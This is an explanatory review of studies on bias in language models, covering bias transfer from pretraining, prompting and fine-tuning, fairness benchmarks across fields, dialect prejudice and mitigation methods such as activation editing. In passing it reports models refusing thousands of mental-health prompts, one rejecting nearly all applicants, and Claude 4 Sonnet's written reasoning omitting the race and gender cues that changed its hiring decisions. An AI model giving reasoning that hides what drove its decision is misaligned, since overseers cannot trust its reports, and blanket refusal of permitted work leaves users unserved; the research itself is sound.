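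The association between a pretrained model's intrinsic bias and its task bias (β₁) was smaller than would be expected if pretraining determined task bias. For biographies, a 0.3 reduction in the intrinsic score, about as much as mitigation achieved for nurses, went with a change of only 0.5% in the task ratio, while a 10% increase in the share of an occupation's biographies that were about women went with a 6.5% increase. For toxicity, a one-standard-deviation increase in intrinsic bias went with a 3.7% increase in false positives, while a 10% increase in the share of a term's mentions that were toxic went with a 6.3% increase.

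The researchers balanced the fine-tuning data by removing biographies until each occupation had as many women as men. The biases hardly changed, and their correlation with the original biases was 0.94. The share of women is evidently a proxy for other differences in the data, such as how people describe male and female surgeons, which remain when the numbers are equal.

In the toxicity task, the researchers also removed every fine-tuning comment that mentioned an identity term. The next table shows how closely the resulting pattern of bias across terms matched that of the ordinary system.

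| | All comments kept | Comments with identity terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained RoBERTa | 1 (the ordinary system) | 0.93 |
| RoBERTa with random weights | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The original pattern disappeared only when the researchers removed both the pretraining and the comments. Either one alone could produce much of the bias, so removing only one did little. This is why pretraining can matter even though changing the pretrained model made little difference. With pretraining, the system classified the word "gay" by itself as toxic. Without pretraining, its accuracy fell from 94.3% to 67.4%, so a developer would not skip pretraining to avoid the bias.

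Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, obtained better results with a different kind of change. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias there, discarded the final classification layer, and fine-tuned the rest on a second task without any further mitigation. For hate speech, the first stage minimised

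task error + α × Σ φ(w)²

where φ(w) is the change in the model's prediction when someone deletes the word w from the text. The sum covers identity words such as "Muslim", so the penalty discourages the model from relying on them. A larger α makes the penalty stronger.

One study transferred models between two hate speech datasets, one from the social network Gab and one from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. It measured bias on 77,000 template sentences by adding up how far the false positive rate for each identity term differed from the overall rate, so lower scores are fairer.

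| Training | Score after final fine-tuning on Gab | Score after final fine-tuning on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|
| Final task only, no mitigation | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Other dataset first, no mitigation | 14.0 | 8.3 |
| Other dataset first, with mitigation | 12.2 | 6.9 |
| Final task only, with mitigation | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Most of the improvement in the third row also appears in the second, so it came from extra training in hate speech detection, not from mitigation. Mitigation mattered more on another test, which used harmless newspaper sentences that mention the same groups. The Gab system correctly left 72.1% of these sentences unflagged with no first stage, 66.7% after an ordinary first stage and 75.3% after a mitigated one. Mitigating bias directly in the final task was usually more effective, but the final developer has to do that work.

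The benefit was smaller when the two tasks differed more. Jin and colleagues also mitigated gender bias in the biography task, then fine-tuned the model for coreference. The gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 9.3 points, smaller than the 10.5 points after an unmitigated first stage but larger than the 8.0 points with no first stage.

The two studies changed RoBERTa at different points. Steed and colleagues altered general associations before the model had learned any task. Jin and colleagues used labelled examples to train the model not to use certain words in a decision, then usually gave it a similar decision. They also found that identity words had little influence after this training, and that further training from those weights had little immediate tendency to increase it. Steed and colleagues consider the results compatible, because in both cases fine-tuning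 could partly replace what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Prompting a model with fixed weights

Many companies now adapt models by prompting them, which leaves the weights unchanged. Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, compared bias before and after prompting in Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3. To avoid a mismatch between metrics, they used the same measure and the same 3,160 coreference sentences both times. For each of 40 occupations, they calculated how often the model chose that occupation when the pronoun was male, minus how often it did so when the pronoun was female.

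To measure bias before prompting, the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations as the next words of a text. They then turned each sentence into a multiple-choice question with the two occupations and "Unknown" as possible answers, sometimes preceded by worked examples. The correlation between occupation biases before and after prompting was at least 0.94 in every model. It was still at least 0.92 when the prompt told the model to promote gender equality or to embrace misogyny. In the smaller Llama 3, the average bias was 27.8% with an ordinary prompt, 25.8% with the best equality prompt and 32.8% with the worst misogynist prompt.

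These correlations describe how bias varies across occupations within one model, while those of Cao and colleagues compare different models. A high correlation within a model does not mean that the amount of bias stays the same, as this invented example shows.

| Occupation | Bias before prompting | Bias after prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter | 40 | 4 |
| Driver | 20 | 2 |
| Cleaner | −20 | −2 |
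| Nurse | −40 | −4 |

The correlation is exactly 1, even though prompting has removed nine-tenths of the bias. The larger Llama 3 showed a similar but less extreme pattern, with average bias falling from 22.0% to 9.9% and a correlation of 0.94. A high correlation within each model also doesn't help much in choosing between models. The smaller Llama 3 had the highest average bias of the four before prompting, but the second lowest when the prompt contained three worked examples.

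*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) extends the same team's work to other attributes. It uses a question-answering benchmark that tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes, and reports these minimum correlations between bias before and after prompting.

| Attribute | Minimum correlation |
|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.99 |
| Age | 0.98 |
| Physical appearance | 0.79 |
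| Religion | 0.69 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.47 |
| Nationality | 0.42 |

Prompting barely changed a model's stereotypes about age but considerably changed those about nationality. The gender results came only from the coreference sentences, which use the pronouns "he" and "she" and occupations from American labour statistics.

In both studies, prompting changed the form of the question but not its subject. A developer could reasonably expect a model that links carpenters with men in running text to do the same in a multiple-choice question. Predicting from this link how the model will rank carpenters' résumés is a much larger step, and neither study tested such rankings.

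### Removing stereotypes before a decision task

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, 2026) extends the study of stereotypes to predictions about people's income, employment and credit. It starts with SocioEconomicQA, a set of questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Before mitigation, Llama 3.1 gave the stereotypical answer an average probability of 0.78 and the other answer 0.22.

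The researchers fine-tuned three models to give the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical answers equal probability. Their training objective has four parts. The first lowers the probability of the stereotypical answer, the second raises the probability of the anti-stereotypical one, and the third keeps answers to unrelated questions close to the original model's. The fourth penalises the squared difference between the two probabilities, which was important because earlier methods without this penalty could overshoot. One left Gemma 2 choosing the anti-stereotypical answer with a probability of 1. With all four parts, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06 in Llama 3.1, from 0.61 to 0.09 in Gemma 2 and from 0.42 to 0.03 in Phi-3.

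They then fine-tuned the altered and unaltered models on three datasets of personal records, which they had rewritten as sentences. Across three models, three datasets and three measures of fairness, the altered model was fairer in 23 of 27 comparisons. For both demographic parity and equalized odds, it did better in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. For each measure, that would happen by chance about 2% of the time if improvements and setbacks were equally likely. For equal accuracy it did better in seven of nine, which is more likely to happen by chance.

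The improvements were much smaller than the reduction in stereotypes. Removing about nine-tenths of Llama 3.1's intrinsic gap reduced its equalized odds gap in predicting income from 0.30 to 0.28. On the small German credit dataset, its equalized odds gap rose from 0.13 to 0.24. Arzaghi and colleagues say their experiments do not establish that less intrinsic bias always means less task bias. They tested only differences between men and women, and only predictions from tables of personal data.

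So removing a stereotype can make a later decision fairer, although Steed and colleagues did not find this. It may have helped here that the stereotypes and the decisions were both about money and work.

### Overwriting as an explanation

These results may differ because the more adaptation changes a model, the less its original bias predicts its bias on the new task. Prompting leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the pattern of bias persisted. Fine-tuning RoBERTa on hundreds of thousands of biographies taught it a great deal about men's and women's occupations, and its original stereotypes no longer affected the results.

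Several results do not fit the idea that training on a new task overwrites the original bias. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues froze their embeddings while training the rest of each system, yet WEAT did not reliably predict task bias. The matched word lists later explained this for coreference but not for hate speech. Cao and colleagues did not fine-tune their models for sentence completion, but the correlations for that task were no more consistent than for the others.

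Jin and colleagues tested more directly whether overwriting weakens the mitigation. They froze the model after the mitigated first stage and trained only a new classification layer, which should have preserved the mitigation if overwriting were the cause. Bias fell in one of the three transfers and rose in the other two. They suggest that a frozen model has less capacity to learn the new task, so the classifier relies on simple cues such as identity words.

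Arzaghi and colleagues also ran their decision tasks with frozen models, which only turned records into numbers for a simple classifier. Averaged over the three models and three datasets, removing the stereotypes reduced the equalized odds gap by about 0.008 with frozen models and about 0.022 with fine-tuned ones. If fine-tuning overwrites biases from pretraining, the reduction should have been larger with frozen models. The fine-tuning method they used, LoRA, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. It may therefore overwrite less than ordinary fine-tuning, but it should still overwrite more than freezing.

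How much a model's biases change does not seem to depend on how many weights are changed. Sivakumar and colleagues compared two models before and after instruction tuning, the general fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests. The models' occupation biases before and after tuning had correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. In another experiment, the researchers changed no weights but began the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as a statement that all flutists are men and all drummers are women. With this prompt, the correlation with the original biases fell from 0.98 to −0.62 in the smaller Llama 3 but was still 0.87 in Falcon.

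A narrower explanation fits more of the evidence. An intrinsic bias is likely to persist if the task depends on the same association that the metric measured and the model learns little about that association during adaptation. A model learns little about which jobs men and women do from instruction tuning, but a lot from a large set of biographies. It can also learn a lot from a prompt full of reversed stereotypes, even though its weights don't change. In the toxicity experiment, removing every comment with an identity term from the fine-tuning data meant that the model learned nothing new about those terms and kept its associations from pretraining. Hate speech detection depends on much more than the word associations that WEAT measures, which would explain the weak correlations for that task. The explanation does not account for the two transfers in which freezing made bias worse, and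 these studies were not designed to test it.

On this account, an employer that only prompts a model to judge résumés should expect many of the model's own stereotypes to affect the results, because the employer has supplied nothing to replace them. If the employer instead fine-tunes the model on its past hiring decisions, it should worry more about the biases in those decisions. The model's original developer usually does not know which approach an employer will take, so the developer's intrinsic bias scores cannot replace a test of the finished screener.

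## Does fairness in one context predict fairness in another?

A company choosing a finished model for a new use would like to rely on tests that others have already run, and developers do publish some. Anthropic, for example, reported that Claude 2 improved on Claude 1 on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of multiple-choice questions that invite stereotyped answers. But few users ask a model questions of this kind, such as whether a girl or a boy is better at maths, with almost no information about either.

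A fairness result from one context could help predict which of several models will be fairest in another, which groups a model will treat worse there, or how large the gap between groups will be. A test may predict one of these well and the others badly.

### Short tests and longer texts

In *Bias in Language Models* (2025), Lum, Anthis and colleagues compared a short test of gender stereotypes with three longer writing tasks. They used 40 occupations, half with mostly male workers and half with mostly female workers. In the short test, they gave the model a fragment such as "accountant is" and added up the probabilities it assigned to 11 male words, such as "he", as the next word. They did the same for 11 female words, then scaled the two totals to add up to 1.

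The longer tasks resemble things people ask chatbots to do:

- write a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have the occupation;
- write a persona, a short sketch of an imaginary customer that product designers use, for someone in the occupation;
- write a paragraph about someone in the occupation for a person learning English.

For each occupation and task, the researchers generated 30 or 64 texts, depending on the model. They counted a text as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were masculine, and as female otherwise.

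Each task was scored in three ways. For each occupation, p_m is the male share, p_f is the female share, p_s is the share that matches the occupation's majority gender, and p_a is the share that goes against it. O is the number of occupations.

neutrality = (1/O) × Σ |p_m − p_f|

skew = (1/O) × Σ (p_m − p_f)

stereotype = (1/O) × Σ (p_s − p_a)

Four invented models show how the scores differ.

| Whom the model writes about | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
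|---|---|---|---|
| Always a man | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always a woman | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always the occupation's majority gender | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Men and women equally often in every occupation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first version of the study, by Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), covered three sizes of Llama 2 and four of Flan-PaLM. Its stereotype score came from sentences like the one about the physician and the secretary. The 2025 version uses the "accountant is" test for all three scores and adds GPT-4 and Mixtral. But the researchers could not obtain next-word probabilities for those two, so the comparison of short and long tasks still covers only the original seven models.

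The next table gives the rank correlations between the short test and each longer task. A value of 1 means both put the models in the same order, and −1 means the orders are reversed.

| Longer task | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Personas | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The average is 0.12. In all nine comparisons, the least biased model on the short test differed from the least biased model on the longer task. A random pick would match about one time in seven, and if the comparisons were independent, nine random picks would all miss about a quarter of the time. When Lum and colleagues considered only the three Llama 2 models, the short test and the longer task had the same least biased model in three of the nine comparisons, as expected by chance.

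Results on the longer tasks were also only weakly correlated with one another. Across all nine models, the correlation averaged over the three scores was 0.04 between bedtime stories and personas, 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises, and 0.18 between personas and English exercises.

Lum and colleagues treated the model with the lowest score as the least biased, even when that score was negative, so a model that always wrote about women would count as the least biased on skew. This flaw affects the counts of matching choices but not the correlations.

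### How much seven models can show

Seven models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. By the usual standard, a rank correlation across seven models must reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.5, which would make the short test moderately useful, a study this small would find a significant result only about one time in five. The observed 0.57 for skew in bedtime stories is compatible with true values from roughly −0.3 to 0.9. Models in the same family also share much of their training, so seven models from two families provide less evidence than seven unrelated ones.

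Chance also distorts the neutrality score. A model equally likely to write about a man or a woman would still score about 0.14 with 30 texts per occupation, the number used for the Llama 2 models, because small samples seldom split exactly in half. It would score about 0.10 with 64 texts, the number used for the Flan-PaLM models.

Lum and colleagues conclude that there is not yet evidence to justify using standard benchmarks as proxies for bias in real use. The data support this conclusion, but not the paper's stronger claim that the benchmarks fail to predict bias in the longer tasks.

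The results for individual occupations show more agreement. For each Llama 2 model, the researchers checked whether the occupations with the strongest stereotypes in the short test also had the strongest in the longer tasks. Averaged over ten wordings of each prompt, the correlations were 0.67 to 0.89 for personas and 0.68 to 0.82 for English exercises.

In the largest Llama 2 model, averaging over ten wordings instead of using one raised the correlation from 0.16 to 0.80 for personas and from 0.27 to 0.82 for English exercises. The main comparison between models used one wording per task, so some of the disagreement there may come from the wording rather than the task.

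For bedtime stories, stereotype scores across occupations correlated negatively with the short test (−0.20 to −0.65), while skew scores correlated positively (0.34 to 0.51). Both can happen if the model writes about more girls in stories than elsewhere, as in this invented example.

| Occupation | Skew, short test | Skew, stories | Stereotype, short test | Stereotype, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
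| Carpenter | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Driver | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Cleaner | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| Nurse | 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The four jobs have the same order from most to least male in the short test and the stories, so the correlation for skew is 1. For the stereotype score it is −0.6. A tester who knew the order from the short test could predict which jobs would have the most male characters in the stories, but not whether most of the characters would be male.

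### Nine fields and twelve datasets

The study by Lum and colleagues covers only gender and occupations, in models that newer ones have long since replaced. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, tested eight models, most of them newer, in nine fields. They gave each of their 12 datasets a weight for the harm that bias could do. Medicine, law, hiring and mental health have a weight of 3. Education, translation and recommendations have a weight of 2, and news summaries and general chatbots have a weight of 1. The overall score is

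HALF = 100 × Σ (w × s) / Σ w

where w is a dataset's weight and s is the model's fairness score on it, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning fairer. The weights are a judgement, and Mekky and colleagues invite users to change them. They note, for instance, that translating medical instructions would deserve a 3.

These scores are from two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering.

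| Task | What the score is based on | Weight | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions with the patient's gender and ethnicity added | Change in accuracy | 3 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| Medical questions with misleading hints added | Fall in accuracy | 3 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| Human rights cases | Differences in F1 between groups | 3 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Causes of mental distress (CAMS) | Change in F1 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
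| Sources of stress (SAD) | Change in F1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Hiring | Share of decisions that change | 3 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Choosing explanations for students | Differences in difficulty | 2 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Translation | Accuracy gap between stereotyped and other sentences | 2 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Film recommendations | Overlap between lists | 2 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| News summaries | Gendered words, missing names and invented names | 1 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
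| Completing sentences | Sentiment and toxicity | 1 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| BBQ | Stereotyped answers | 1 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

In Mekky and colleagues' comparison of eight models, weighting the scores by harm swaps only two pairs of adjacent models in the ranking. GPT-4.1 scores 47.6 overall and o4-mini 58.5. GPT-4.1 ranks fifth with or without the weights, and its unweighted average across the 12 datasets is 48.6. The paper reports that weighting changed the ranking substantially and that GPT-4.1 fell from second place, but its "unweighted" column, which gives GPT-4.1 a score of 60.3, matches the BBQ scores alone rather than the average of all 12 datasets. This mistake does not affect the scores for individual datasets, which vary widely.

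Those scores are harder to compare than they look, because they measure different things. The medical questions with misleading hints do not even compare social groups. They test whether a model changes its answer when the question mentions, say, what other doctors believe. To put everything on one scale, the researchers compared each model with the average of all eight:

z = (the model's bias − average bias) / standard deviation across the models

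s = 1 / (1 + e^z)

A model with average bias therefore scores 0.5, however large or small that average is. On CAMS, a mental health dataset, stating a person's gender, ethnicity or age changed GPT-4.1's F1 by an average of 2.35 points. It scored only 0.10 because most of the other models changed by about a point or less. The same change on SAD, the other mental health dataset, would have scored about 0.57, because two of the Llama models lost 11 and 15 points there, which made the other models look fairer by comparison. Those losses came mainly from the two models refusing to answer thousands of the prompts.

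GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on CAMS, where it was the most affected of the eight models, and 0.77 on film recommendations, where it was the least affected. These scores do not show that it is more biased about mental health than about films. Comparing the order of the models within each dataset is safer than comparing scores, because converting the results to a common scale does not change that order. Sentence completion is an exception because its formula gives higher scores to more negative text, although the researchers treat positive sentiment as better elsewhere.

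Some of the models' fairness rankings agree closely across tasks. In the hiring task, the researchers took 500 pairs of résumés and job advertisements, added phrases such as "Arab female" to the résumés, and counted how often the decision changed. It changed in 9.1% of cases for Claude 4 and 37.0% for the smallest Llama model. These figures don't show whether the changes helped or harmed the applicants. The eight models' ranking on hiring has a correlation of 0.90 with their ranking on the medical questions that mention gender and ethnicity. This counts against Mekky and colleagues' conclusion that bias does not transfer predictably between fields.

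Much of that agreement comes from the gap between the three small Llama models and the five larger models. Among the five larger models, the correlation is 0.70, but five models are too few to support a firm conclusion. A company could learn something about fairness in hiring from the medical test if it is choosing between a very small model and a leading one, but it should expect to learn less if it is choosing between two leading models.

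The models' fairness ranking on the human rights cases is almost the reverse of their ranking on hiring, with a correlation of −0.89. The small Llama models had the smallest differences between groups because they did badly for everyone. With cases grouped by the country being sued, their average F1 scores were 12 to 25 out of 100, compared with 46 to 60 for the larger models. Comparisons of fairness between contexts can therefore reflect how well the models do the task rather than how evenly they treat groups.

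### The same measure in different settings

We can compare contexts without changing the measure in two of the tasks. In the education task, a model chooses one of five explanations of a topic, ranging from simple to advanced. In one version, the prompt gives a student's gender and ethnicity, and the model acts as a teacher choosing for that student. In the other, the model acts as the student and chooses for itself.

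GPT-4.1's measured gender bias was 0.00 as the student and 0.57 as the teacher. GPT-4.1-mini showed the reverse pattern, with 0.83 as the student and 0.07 as the teacher. Across the eight models, the correlation between the two roles was −0.38, so a low score in one role did not indicate a low score in the other. The measure divides the differences between groups by how much the model's own choices vary, so even a large value may reflect a small difference in difficulty.

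Translation was far more stable. The test has 2,000 English sentences about people in various occupations, and in half of them the pronoun fits the stereotype. The bias score is a model's accuracy at preserving gender in those sentences minus its accuracy in the others. All eight models scored above zero in all seven target languages, with scores from 0.12 to 0.57. The order of the models hardly changed between languages, with a correlation of 0.93 between Arabic and Spanish. The largest of the three Llama models had the highest bias in every language.

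The translation task uses the same English sentences and the same links between gender and occupation for every target language. This fits the explanation suggested earlier for bias transfer from pretraining, that a bias persists when the new task depends on the same association. That explanation doesn't account for why the results changed so much when the role changed from student to teacher, since the topics and groups stayed the same.

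### Adding one sentence

Adding even one irrelevant sentence to a prompt can change a model's measured bias. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* with 360 sentence templates that each mention two people, such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The model fills the blank with "she" or "he". Nothing in the sentence indicates the mechanic's gender, so an unbiased model would choose each pronoun half the time.

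The researchers presented every template in five settings:

- by itself;
- after a sentence in which the mechanic tells the customer that "her" car will be ready in the morning;
- after the same sentence with "his" instead of "her";
- after "The sky is blue";
- after "North is south".

In all five models, a feminine pronoun for one person made the model more likely to choose a feminine pronoun for the other, even though the customer's gender is no evidence of the mechanic's. The sentences about the sky and the north had less effect in every model except Llama 3.1.

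Kumar and colleagues also compared the models' choices with ratings of how feminine people consider each role, which were available for 279 of the templates. Given the sentence alone, four of the five models chose "she" significantly more often for the more feminine roles. When a sentence about the other person came first, the correlation remained significant only in Llama 3.1, and only when the added pronoun was masculine. A tester who used only pairs of sentences would therefore have found almost none of this stereotyping, but the models were still not fair, because they were basing the pronoun on the other person's gender.

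If a model simply repeated the last pronoun, a developer might be able to correct for the habit. To find out whether something less regular was happening, the researchers compared the two possible orders of each pair of sentences. In one order, the customer's pronoun comes first and the model chooses the mechanic's. In the other, the mechanic's comes first and the model chooses the customer's. The measure is

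ΔC = |agreement in one order − agreement in the other| − (shift in the mechanic's pronoun + shift in the customer's pronoun)

Agreement is 1 if the two pronouns always match, 0 if they match half the time, and −1 if they never match. Each shift is the difference between a person's averages in the two orders, where "she" counts as 1 and "he" as −1.

Suppose that the first pronoun is feminine half the time and that the model always repeats it. Agreement is 1 in both orders, neither average shifts, and ΔC is 0. Now suppose that the model repeats the pronoun when the customer comes first but switches to the opposite pronoun when the mechanic comes first. Each person is still "she" half the time in both orders, so the averages still don't shift. But agreement is 1 in one order and −1 in the other, and ΔC is 2. Neither a fixed preference for "she" or "he" nor a fixed habit of repetition can explain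 this result. Kumar and colleagues call the dependence on context irreducible when ΔC is above 0.

| Model | Share of 180 sentence pairs with irreducible dependence |
|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 52% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 39% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19% |

The researchers conclude that in such cases a tester would have to test each context separately. There are several reasons to treat the percentages with caution. A pair counts if ΔC is above 0 with the answer options listed in either order, and the order made a large difference. For GPT-OSS, over a quarter of the pairs counted when the masculine pronoun was listed first, but only 3% did when the feminine pronoun was first. Some values just above 0 could also be due to chance. The formula in the paper's appendix calculates agreement by multiplying the separate frequencies of the two pronouns. As written, this could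 never give a ΔC above 0, so the researchers presumably used how often the pronouns occurred together.

The models also had trouble identifying which of the two people the blank referred to. They were right only 45% to 74% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. Confusing the mechanic with the customer could lead a model to reuse the customer's pronoun. All five models were small, with at most 22 billion weights, and four ran in a compressed form that stores the weights less precisely. Larger models may identify the right person more often and be less affected by the extra sentence.

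The choice between "she" and "he" is artificial as well. Kumar and colleagues excluded "they" because it does not presuppose a gender and so is not equivalent to the other two. But a person who didn't know the mechanic's gender might well write "they", and a model that did so in all five settings would pass the test. The experiment shows that an irrelevant sentence can change a forced guess, but not how often one changes a decision about a real person.

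### Prejudice against dialects

Research on dialect gives some of the best evidence that a bias can persist from one context to another. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which language models expressed comparatively positive stereotypes about African Americans when the text named their race, but made negative judgements when only features of African-American English suggested the writer's race. A test that names groups would therefore miss this bias in a system that reads what people write in their own dialect.

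The bias may persist because several stages of development contribute to it. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that filters remove a disproportionate amount of African-American English from training text, so it appears in 0.007% to 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Reward models, which score answers during fine-tuning, often give lower scores to text in this dialect. A user's prompt does not change the training text or the fine-tuning.

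Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, looked for dialect prejudice in three housing decisions: screening a tenant, accepting a neighbour and choosing a roommate. They wrote 260 sentences in four versions with the same meaning, in Standard American English, African-American English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how strongly ten models associated each version with adjectives that matter in housing. The models' biases varied with both the racial identity and the prestige of the dialects, so the prejudice was not confined to African-American English. But the three decisions are closely related, and the researchers used the same kind of measurement for all of them, so the results are weaker evidence about a distant context such as medical advice.

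Testing a model in one context may reveal the direction of its bias in another context but not the size. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) tested models on pairs of tweets with the same intended meaning, one in Standard American English and one in African-American English. Earlier research had found that models link African-American English to more negative stereotypes when they judge tweets one at a time. The bias was significantly worse when the models compared the two tweets directly. An employer who tested a system on one application letter at a time, and then used it to rank applicants, could predict which dialect it would mark down but underestimate by how much.

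## Does bias mitigation hold in contexts it was not built for?

Developers who find a bias usually try to reduce it by changing the training data, the model or the prompt. In a new context, this mitigation may stop working, or it may keep working where it does harm. Suppose an employer tells a language model to ignore applicants' gender, and tests show that the instruction works. If the employer then adds a page about the company to the prompt and the model starts to favour one gender, the mitigation has stopped working. If the same instruction makes a clinic's chatbot ignore that a patient is a woman, the mitigation still works, but the patient may get bad advice. A stronger instruction might help the employer but would make the clinic's problem worse.

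### Hiring prompts with realistic detail

Earlier studies had found that telling a model not to discriminate removed most race and gender bias in basic hiring tests. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still worked in prompts closer to those a real employer might write. They changed the names on 111 real résumés from information technology workers to suggest a Black or white, male or female applicant, then asked models whether to offer an interview. Each prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles. The realistic prompts added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. Some also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

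With simple prompts, the interview rates for Black and white applicants differed by about 2 percentage points or less in four open-weight models. When the prompts included details about Meta, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, also became biased, but only under some conditions.

| Prompt for the commercial models | Racial gap in interview rates |
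|---|---|
| Simple, with a yes-or-no answer | Near 0 |
| Details about Meta, with a yes-or-no answer | 6 to 9 points |
| Details about Meta, with reasoning before the answer | None measurable |
| The same, plus "top 10%" | The gap returned |

The last row uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Claude 4 Sonnet, which rejected nearly everyone. An employer who tested only the third kind of prompt would have concluded that asking for reasons solved the problem.

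In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet offered interviews to Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often than to white and male ones. Its decision on 63 résumés changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender, but its written reasoning never mentioned either, so reading that reasoning would not have revealed the bias.

Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. The researchers suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but removing it left them about the same size. A tester who looked only for discrimination against Black applicants or women would have missed these results.

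### Editing the model instead of the prompt

Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model calculates as it processes text. Their method resembles the removal of a gender direction from word embeddings, but it acts while the model is running and does not set the gender component to zero. They first compared average activations for texts about different groups to find a direction associated with race and another associated with gender. They then moved each activation to the midpoint between the two groups along that direction:

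v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, with length 1, and b is the midpoint. Suppose, for example, that texts about men average 6 along the gender direction and texts about women average 4, so b is 5. Activations of 6.3 and 3.8 along that direction would both become 5. Setting both to 0 would also make them equal, but 0 is far from the model's normal values. That may be why the simpler method of zeroing the component severely damaged the Gemma 3 models.

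The researchers found the directions using synthetic decision scenarios, then tested the edit on real résumés with company details. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. Some résumés gave no names but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown. The models had favoured applicants linked to the Black colleges, and the edit removed most of that difference.

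The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, by 0.1 points in Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points in Gemma 3 12B. An employer that uses a commercial model over the internet usually cannot edit the model's activations, so the provider would have to do it.

These results are encouraging for new hiring prompts, but they don't show that the edit works for new tasks or attributes. The researchers compared only Black with white applicants and men with women, and their prompts usually lacked a detailed job description. Someone also has to choose which attributes to edit. An edit for race and gender is not designed to remove caste bias, for example.

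### The same question asked the other way round

A user can change the context just by wording a question differently. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, compared statements such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men", which express the same stereotype in positive and negative terms. They define framing disparity as

bias with positive wording − bias with negative wording

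On BBQ questions about disability, Llama 3.1 8B had a bias score of 0.9 with positive or neutral wording and 13.1 with negative wording, where 0 means no overall lean towards stereotypes. A tester who used only positive or neutral wording would have thought the model was almost fair. Averaging the two sets can also be misleading. Llama 3.2 3B leaned against the stereotypes in one set (−13.3) and towards them in the other (28.1), so its average of 7.4 understates the bias in both.

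Wording can also change which group a model favours. In yes-or-no decisions about people, Gemma 3 12B favoured non-binary people over men when "yes" was the favourable answer, and men over non-binary people when "no" was. For an otherwise evenly balanced decision, the scores correspond to an advantage of about 5 percentage points for non-binary people in the first case and about 6 points for men in the second.

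Lim and colleagues tested existing prompts and procedures for reducing bias. All of them reduced framing disparity on BBQ, but they sometimes increased it in the yes-or-no decisions. A developer who tested these methods only on BBQ would have overestimated their reliability.

DeFrame has the model answer a question, rewrite it with the opposite framing, write guidelines for answering both versions fairly, and revise its first answer. Across eight models, this reduced framing disparity on BBQ by an average of 92% and bias by 93%. The improvement was smaller on open-ended questions that invited stereotypes, where the gap between framings in Llama 3.1 8B's rate of harmful answers fell from 3.1 points to 1.7. The method needs four model calls per question, and the main tests used models with at most 14 billion parameters. It also depends on the designer knowing in advance that the wording may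 change. The tests do not establish whether it would help with a new task or an unfamiliar social group.

### When ignoring gender does harm

Anthis and colleagues point out that lenders have to disregard a person's sex, but doctors may need to know it. An invented example shows how hiding sex from a medical model could harm patients while satisfying the usual fairness measures.

Suppose 30% of women and 2% of men with certain symptoms have a disease, and doctors order a scan when the risk exceeds 20%. A model given each patient's sex recommends scans for the women. If mitigation removes this information and half the patients are women, the model can only assign everyone the average risk of 16%, so nobody gets a scan. Men and women now receive scans at the same rate, which satisfies demographic parity. The decisions also satisfy equalized odds, because the false negative rate is 100% and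 the false positive rate is 0% for both sexes. But the system now misses every woman with the disease, whereas before it would have recommended scans for all of them.

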